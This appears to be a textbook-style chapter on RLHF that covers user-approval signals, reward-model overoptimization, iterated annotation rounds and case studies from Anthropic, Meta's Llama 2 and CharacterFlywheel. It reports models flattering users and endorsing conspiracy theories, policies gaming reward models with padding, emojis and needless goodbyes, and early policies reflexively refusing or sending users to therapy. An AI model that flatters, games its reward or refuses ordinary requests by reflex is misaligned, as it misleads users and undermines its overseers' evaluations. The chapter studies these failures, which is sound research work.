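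The argument against training on approval is that users give it before they see the consequences. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, includes users who asked for a message to a partner or relative and accepted the draft with replies such as "perfect". It found about 50 instances in which people sent such messages and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Feedback collected on the draft would not have included that regret. In another 50 or so, people came to believe conspiracy theories or other distorted accounts that the assistant had endorsed. Most never expressed regret, so asking them again later wouldn't have helped either. Such cases were very rare, and the study could count only those that users mentioned in the same conversation.

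Users also seem to favour agreement more than annotators do, at least on some subjects. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) had an AI grader assess whether users' claims were valid and how far each response agreed with them. They measured the preference for agreement as the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable response minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

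| Claims in the conversation | Chatbot Arena (users' votes) | HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | Community Alignment (annotators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement was weak, and much of it was appropriate because the user was right. The exception, shown in the last row, is that Chatbot Arena's voters strongly preferred responses that took the user's side when the user made an unjustified claim about a moral question or a conflict with another person. These voters also favoured agreement more when the stakes were high (by 16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8), whereas HH-RLHF's crowdworkers favoured it more when the stakes were low.

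Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that the datasets differ in their prompts, responses and instructions as well as in who judged, so the table can't show that being a real user causes the difference. The judges also chose between two responses rather than giving a single response a thumbs up or down. Still, the pattern fits what happened with GPT-4o. Approval is probably a decent guide when users can check the answer or when their taste matters most, but a poor one when they want support for a decision they may regret.

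### Monitoring, selecting and training

Whether these weaknesses matter depends on how the developer uses the reactions. The safest use is monitoring, which leaves the policy unchanged. Han's team propose using the heart model to block any release that would lower the rate of heart reactions, because the model's forecasts were accurate. They would combine it with checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, since the score alone mostly measures positive tone.

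A drop in approval is worth investigating, but GPT-4o showed that a rise is a poor reason to launch a model. Individual thumbs-downs are also useful if annotators read the conversations and separate real faults from truths that the user didn't want to hear. Monitoring approval becomes riskier when a developer tests many candidates and releases the one users like best. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had narrowed many versions of the April update to a handful before one stood out in live tests. Choosing a version because users prefer it favours flattery, even if no reward model rewards flattery during training.

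A riskier use is choosing among finished responses, as Nie and colleagues did for CharacterFlywheel's supervised fine-tuning. The current policy had written every candidate, so selection couldn't introduce behaviour that the policy never produces.

This protection weakens when a developer repeats the selection. Suppose 1% of a policy's responses end with a needless goodbye, and the scorer always ranks those responses highest. The best of four responses will then contain a goodbye 3.9% of the time. If the policy learns to match the selected responses exactly, three more rounds raise the share to 15%, then 47%, then 92%. Han's training also repeated best-of-four selection, but other rewards, a low weight and the KL penalty presumably kept "bye" to 2.8%.

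Direct training carries the most risk, because the policy keeps changing in whatever direction earns approval and can reach behaviour that was rare or absent at the start. Giving approval a small weight helps, but developers can't know in advance how small it needs to be. Han's team chose theirs by training several versions and examining the results, and even at a weight of 0.1 the share of responses with "bye" nearly tripled. They suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is already high, so that charm can't make up for a worse answer, but they had not tried this.

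Nie and colleagues decided against direct training partly because an attempt in version 12 of CharacterFlywheel failed, but they still call it an open question how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

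## How the reward model is refined round by round

A reward model is trained on responses that earlier policies wrote. As training changes the policy, the reward model is before long scoring responses unlike any that annotators compared. For example, if the annotated answers run from 50 to 200 words and the longer ones usually win, the policy may start writing 800-word answers full of padding. The reward model may score these too highly because its training data has no answers like them.

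The reward model's scores can become unreliable as the policy changes, so developers have annotators compare the current policy's responses, retrain the reward model on those comparisons, and then train the policy again. How often they need to repeat this depends on how far the policy can move before the scores become unreliable.

### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this distance at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Having people judge the policy at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model from InstructGPT in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels, optimized a policy against each one, and used the gold model to check whether the responses had really improved.

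They plotted both scores on the vertical axis and the KL divergence from the starting policy on the horizontal axis. The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the average gold score followed one formula for best-of-N sampling and another for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

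The starting policy scores zero. The constant $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the reward model's errors pull it back down; both values depend on the method. The formulas use the square root because, for a small change to the policy, the score changes roughly in proportion to the size of the change, while the KL divergence grows with its square. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) had already reported that the reward score rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ for much of training.

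In best-of-N sampling, the KL divergence equals $\ln N - (N-1)/N$. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gold score peaks at $\alpha^2/4\beta = 0.8$ when $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 responses. Choosing among 60,000 responses lowers the gold score to 0.53, although the small reward model scores those choices higher.

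For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and its height is $\beta d$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, again chosen for illustration, the curve looks like this:

| $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

A policy that keeps training long enough ends up worse than when it started.

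One of the paper's examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model scored "A sponge" highest among 10 responses and a description of a tornado highest among 100. From the first to the second, the small model's score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Single questions don't follow the curve neatly, though. With 30,000 responses, the small model's top choice was a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly higher than the sponge.

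Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to the starting policy, because it makes the curve infinitely steep there. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to get the same improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

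Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score held up for longer. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models barely beat guessing. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, while making four passes through the same comparisons was no better than making one. A larger policy gained less from training because it started out better, but it peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given KL divergence. It only kept the policy from moving further, much like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

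Methods that train the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. Correcting for length changed the results at each distance from the starting policy but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

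### What another round can fix

Gao and colleagues give two reasons why the gold score falls behind, the first of which is noise. If the reward model's random errors vary as much as true quality does, a response that scores 2 points above average is only about 1 point better than average. This simple kind of noise wastes some of the optimization but never makes the policy worse, so they attribute the decline after the peak mostly to unfamiliar responses, on which the reward model's errors are no longer random. They connect noise with $\alpha$ and unfamiliar responses with $\beta$.

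New comparisons on the current policy's responses make those responses familiar again. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a fresh reward model for each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

With the values from the table, a policy that travels a distance of 10 scores 0.79 after one round, 3.56 after two and 6.33 after four. The extra term contains only $\beta$, so repeated rounds do nothing about noise. The formula implies that doubling the number of rounds doubles the highest possible score, which can't continue indefinitely. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail when each round became very short, but did not test this.

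Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of annotators. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions. The reward models moved closer to the gold model every round, but most methods gained little after the third, and a small amount of overoptimization remained after the fourth. In every round, the full distributions of the two models' scores also diverged again late in training, which the average scores did not show.

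The researchers varied three parts of the process:

| Choice | Options tested | What worked |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for the reward model | Latest round only, an equal-sized sample from all rounds, or everything | Everything |
| Reward for the policy | Latest reward model, or several combined | About equal for the smaller reward models |
| Starting point for the policy | The original fine-tuned model, the last round's policy, or a blend of their weights | The original model |

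Pooling all the data helped most at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Beyond 200, the policy from a single round fell below its starting quality, while policies from the fourth round stayed above it if they had started from the original model. Pooling also makes reward model training take longer every round. Combining several reward models helped more when they were larger, at 160 million parameters, and the best combinations performed almost as well as pooling the data.

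Starting from the last round's policy keeps its faults along with the useful learning that makes this approach seem efficient. Policies that had overoptimized in an early round did not recover, even with a better reward model. Blending the old and new weights worked better, but the worst cases still did not recover. These results are a problem for Gao's formula, which assumes that each round continues from the one before.

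All these models are tiny by current standards, and the gold model's labels have none of the inconsistency or misreading found in human annotations. The gold model also defines what counts as good, so the experiments can't show the effect of tastes that annotators share, and new rounds don't remove that effect.

### One round, step by step

Anthropic's and Meta's accounts differ in detail, but together they suggest a procedure like this:

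1. **Sample the current policy.** Deploy it to users, or have annotators chat with it, and keep the conversations.
2. **Pick prompts.** Remove private, unsafe and duplicate conversations, balance the rest, and favour prompts that the policy handles unreliably.
3. **Collect new pairs.** Generate at least two responses to each prompt, including some from the current policy, and have annotators compare them under the existing guidelines.
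4. **Test the old reward model on the new pairs.** A large drop in accuracy means that it no longer suits the policy.
5. **Retrain the reward model.** Start from the original language model and use all the old and new pairs, except some from each batch for testing.
6. **Train the policy.** Begin from an early checkpoint, use recent prompts, and stop before the score rises suspiciously far.
7. **Test the policy.** Compare it with its predecessor using people, a reward model that did not guide the training, and a limited live release.
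8. **Repeat.** Release the new policy if it passes, and return to the first step either way.

Step 6 is consistent with Wolf's results. Anthropic trained a new model in each round, Meta started each Llama 2 version from the base model, and training in CharacterFlywheel started from Llama 3.1 70B.

CharacterFlywheel uses user reactions at step 6, where predicted reactions help rank responses for supervised fine-tuning, and at step 7, where they help the team evaluate a finished model. Nie and colleagues rebuild the fine-tuning set with every update, keeping the highest-scoring response to each recent prompt if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. The set can include responses from a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trains in parallel but doesn't deploy, so the smaller deployed model can learn from the larger one. Because preference scores aren't comparable across prompts, the fixed threshold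 presumably discards a larger share of long conversations, which tend to score lower.

### Anthropic's weekly updates and Llama 2's batches

Bai and colleagues ran one of the first programmes of this kind, and it produced the HH-RLHF dataset. Crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's latest models, which had 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. Roughly every week, the team added the new comparisons to the old ones and trained new reward models and policies.

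Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses more alike, so crowdworkers comparing responses from a single policy would have seen little difference between them. The team therefore deployed several versions of the policy at once, taken from different rounds and different points in training. This also let the team compare the versions directly.

The final reward model was 74% accurate on pairs from the earliest models, 70% on pairs chosen with best-of-N sampling and 67% on pairs from the weekly rounds. Bai and colleagues take the decline as a sign of progress, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. Held-out accuracy can therefore fall from round to round while the reward model and the language model trained against it both improve.

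To check that the newer pairs were better and not just additional, the team trained two policies, each with a reward model trained on a similar amount of data. One reward model used about 44,000 early comparisons, and the other used about 15,000 of each of the three kinds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

The team also found an easy way to look for overoptimization. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the models to train a policy. The two models gave the policy similar scores for roughly the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other one. The method can miss errors that both models share, and shared errors are likely when both halves of the data come from the same annotators.

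Another Anthropic result shows that repeated rounds can stop helping when the new data has the same gaps as the old. Some early policies told users to seek therapy or professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. In the harmlessness task, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful of two responses. This exposed many faults but produced few examples of a very good reply to a harmful request, such as one that explains the problem and tries to change the user's mind. A stock refusal or a referral to a therapist already scored near the top of the range. More pairs of the same kind would not have supplied the missing examples. The team reduced the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and proposed asking crowdworkers to pick the best response instead.

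Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for *Llama 2* in weekly batches and trained five successive versions with RLHF. According to the paper, a reward model's accuracy can degrade quickly without examples from the latest policy, so the team gathered new preferences before training each version. Meta trained the first reward models on open datasets while annotation was starting. It kept those pairs in the training data afterwards because they did no visible harm and might make reward hacking harder.

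Llama 2's third version was worse than earlier ones at writing poems that rhyme. Meta had trained it only on the best responses from the previous version, so a skill that those responses didn't show could fade. For later versions, Meta added top-scoring responses from all the earlier rounds. It says this fixed the problem but gives no figures. This suggests keeping old responses for training the policy, in addition to the old comparisons that Wolf's experiments suggest keeping for the reward model.

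Meta checked for overoptimization with a second, more general reward model trained on open data, and saw no divergence between its scores and those of the models in use. Meta also collected responses from both the new policy and the previous one for the next batch of annotation. The comparisons used to train the next reward model therefore also showed whether the policy had got worse, without extra annotation.

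### Four batches from CharacterFlywheel

CharacterFlywheel gives a closer view of how quickly a reward model goes out of date. Nie and colleagues trained four reward models between September and December 2024. Each learned from all the data collected up to its date, and the team tested every model on every batch. These are the accuracies on finished conversations:

| Reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
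|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model's accuracy dropped about 15 points on a batch collected less than four weeks later. In live chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51% on the next three batches, which is close to chance. Once a batch was added to the training data, accuracy on it rose to over 70% for finished conversations and stayed there.

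In the table, the September model's accuracy dropped immediately and then stayed about level. Gradual drift in the policy, the usual explanation, doesn't fully explain this pattern, because drift alone should have lowered accuracy with each later batch. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. Another possibility is that the reward model partly learned to recognise features typical of whichever model wrote the better responses in a batch. That would help on other pairs from the same batch but be useless once the mix of models changed.

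Either way, a developer shouldn't rely on the figures over 70%. When a reward model is used to train the next policy, it scores responses that no annotator has judged, so its accuracy may be closer to the 56–62% it achieves on future batches. This is a good reason to keep each round of training short.

The lower left of the table is more encouraging, because the December model was as accurate on September's pairs as on December's. Nie and colleagues credit their stable annotation guidelines for this. Suppose instead that September's annotators prefer a response with an emoji in 70% of otherwise equal pairs, and that new guidelines cut this to 30% in December. With equal amounts of data from each month, the emoji wins half the time, so the reward model learns to ignore emojis, which matches neither set of guidelines. A developer who has to change a rule should probably relabel or remove the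 older pairs it affects.

### The failure of version 12

Meta tested each new CharacterFlywheel model on live traffic for a week, usually giving 10% of users the new model and comparing them with another 10% on the current one. It measured engagement breadth, or how regularly people used the characters, and engagement depth, or how much active users used them. Of the eight versions released after the public launch in July 2024, seven improved engagement. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

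Version 12 raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%. But before the release, the reward model had scored version 12's responses higher than the older model's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, compared with 50% to 65% for most successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, version 12 won only 43.7% of the time.

Nie and colleagues concluded that the policy had overfitted to the user traffic that supplied the reward model's training data. Its responses to those prompts scored well, but people didn't find them more engaging. Gao and colleagues had measured the same pattern with a simulated rater rather than real users.

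The team responded by setting a rule that a new model's win rate on the reward model should stay below 65%, ideally near 60%, and that a large gap between user and internal traffic counts as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 followed the rule, and engagement rose again. Version 14 gained 8.8% in engagement breadth and 11.2% in depth.

A model can be rejected for scoring too well because the reward model overstated progress even when training went smoothly. Before the launch, human annotators preferred each new version to the last in 50.2–52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model's estimates were 53.6–57.6%. If people notice only small improvements between rounds, a reward-model win rate of 70% more likely means that the new version exploited a weakness in the reward model than that its quality suddenly jumped.

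Little evidence supports the exact threshold, which comes from one failure and a handful of successes. Version 12 also followed an unusually strong release, used far more emojis than earlier versions, and appears to have used predicted user reactions directly as a reward, any of which could have contributed to the result. A developer with a different reward model would need to find a different limit, and a fixed limit would also block a real breakthrough. The gap between the two kinds of traffic is probably a more useful warning, because a real improvement should show up in both.

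### Choosing what to annotate next

The best conversations to select are those that will teach the reward model or the policy the most. Meta looks for prompts where the scores of several responses vary widely, rather than prompts with low average scores.

Suppose four responses to a long role-play prompt score −2.0, −2.1, −1.9 and −2.0, and four responses to a request for advice score 0.5, 2.5, −1.0 and 2.0. The role-play prompt has the lower average, but its responses are about equally good, and their low scores may only reflect the conversation's length. The policy can write a good answer to the advice prompt but often doesn't. The standard deviations are 0.07 and 1.37, so the variance rule selects the advice prompt.

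The rule is especially useful for GRPO. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards, so trivial differences among the role-play responses produce adjustments as large as those for the advice prompt. Training on many prompts like the role-play one would mostly fit the policy to noise.

Meta uses the variance rule mainly to choose prompts for reinforcement learning, but it also lists the same kind of difficulty score among the measures for balancing the conversations it sends to annotators. For annotation, the most useful labels are on pairs where the reward model can't reliably identify the better response. A wide spread of scores isn't quite the right target because the model may already rank the two responses correctly and with high confidence, in which case a new label adds almost nothing.

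Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, describe a way to find those pairs. The team, at Google DeepMind, added 100 small networks to one reward model. Each starts from different random weights and gives its own prediction of which response will win. On familiar pairs the networks learn to agree, and on unfamiliar ones they differ. For every prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 possible pairs, and the system asks about the pair on which the predictions vary most. Three invented pairs show how this works:

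| Pair | Predicted chance that A wins | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clearly good answer and a poor one | All 100 networks give 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Two equally good answers | All 100 give 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Two answers of an unfamiliar kind | Half give 90%, half give 10% | 50% | 0.16 |

An ordinary reward model would give 50% for both the unfamiliar pair and the pair of equally good answers. The networks' disagreement on the unfamiliar pair shows that annotators could settle it, while a label on the equally good answers would be nearly random. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral."

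### Training on recent conversations

The prompts for reinforcement learning also go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained two copies of the same model, one with prompts from the latest model's traffic and the other with prompts from earlier versions. In a live test, the copy trained with recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth. The gain in depth is large for a change that needs no new annotation, and equals more than half of version 11's gain.

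Each prompt in these chats includes the whole conversation so far, including the character's own earlier replies. Meta keeps that history fixed and trains the model only on the next response. If the history comes from an old model, the policy is trained to continue conversations in a style it no longer uses and to recover from its predecessor's mistakes instead of its own. Recent prompts also reflect what users currently talk about and which characters are popular. The test doesn't separate these effects, but refreshing the prompts helps with all of them.

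### Updating after every 64 comparisons

If shorter rounds are better, a developer might update both models continuously. Asghari and colleagues tried this with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, updating the reward model and then the policy after every 64 comparisons. They compared this method with collecting all the data from the starting policy and with retraining from scratch every 25,600 comparisons.

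Continuous updating did much better than collecting all the comparisons in advance, and choosing informative pairs improved results further. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the full method matched a policy trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses. Updating the policy continuously without a reward model did not produce competitive results.

Earlier methods of this kind tended to improve for a while and then collapse. If the reward model gives response A an 80% chance of beating response B, the policy normally receives a signal of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for A and −0.3 for B. Adding a small positive constant to both signals prevented the collapse. With a constant of 0.02, the signals would be 0.32 and −0.28. Training more slowly or returning to an earlier checkpoint also prevented the collapse, but gave a worse policy.

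The paper also projects that a million comparisons would be as useful as a billion collected the old way. This projection extrapolates the old method's curve to 5,000 times as much data as the experiment used, so it's much less certain than the tenfold saving.

A bigger limitation is that no people took part. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro made every choice, using Bradley–Terry probabilities, and then evaluated the final policies. It was far larger than the models in training, so its preferences were hard to learn, but they never changed and did not depend on who was asked. The method would gain less from real annotators if the small networks treated disagreement between people as model uncertainty.

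Updating a model every few minutes from live use would also leave little time for checks. Meta's live tests alone take a week, and one of them revealed version 12's loss of engagement. Such a fast system would need automatic checks that could catch this kind of failure. A reward model can't provide them alone, since version 12 scored higher on user traffic than the versions that worked.
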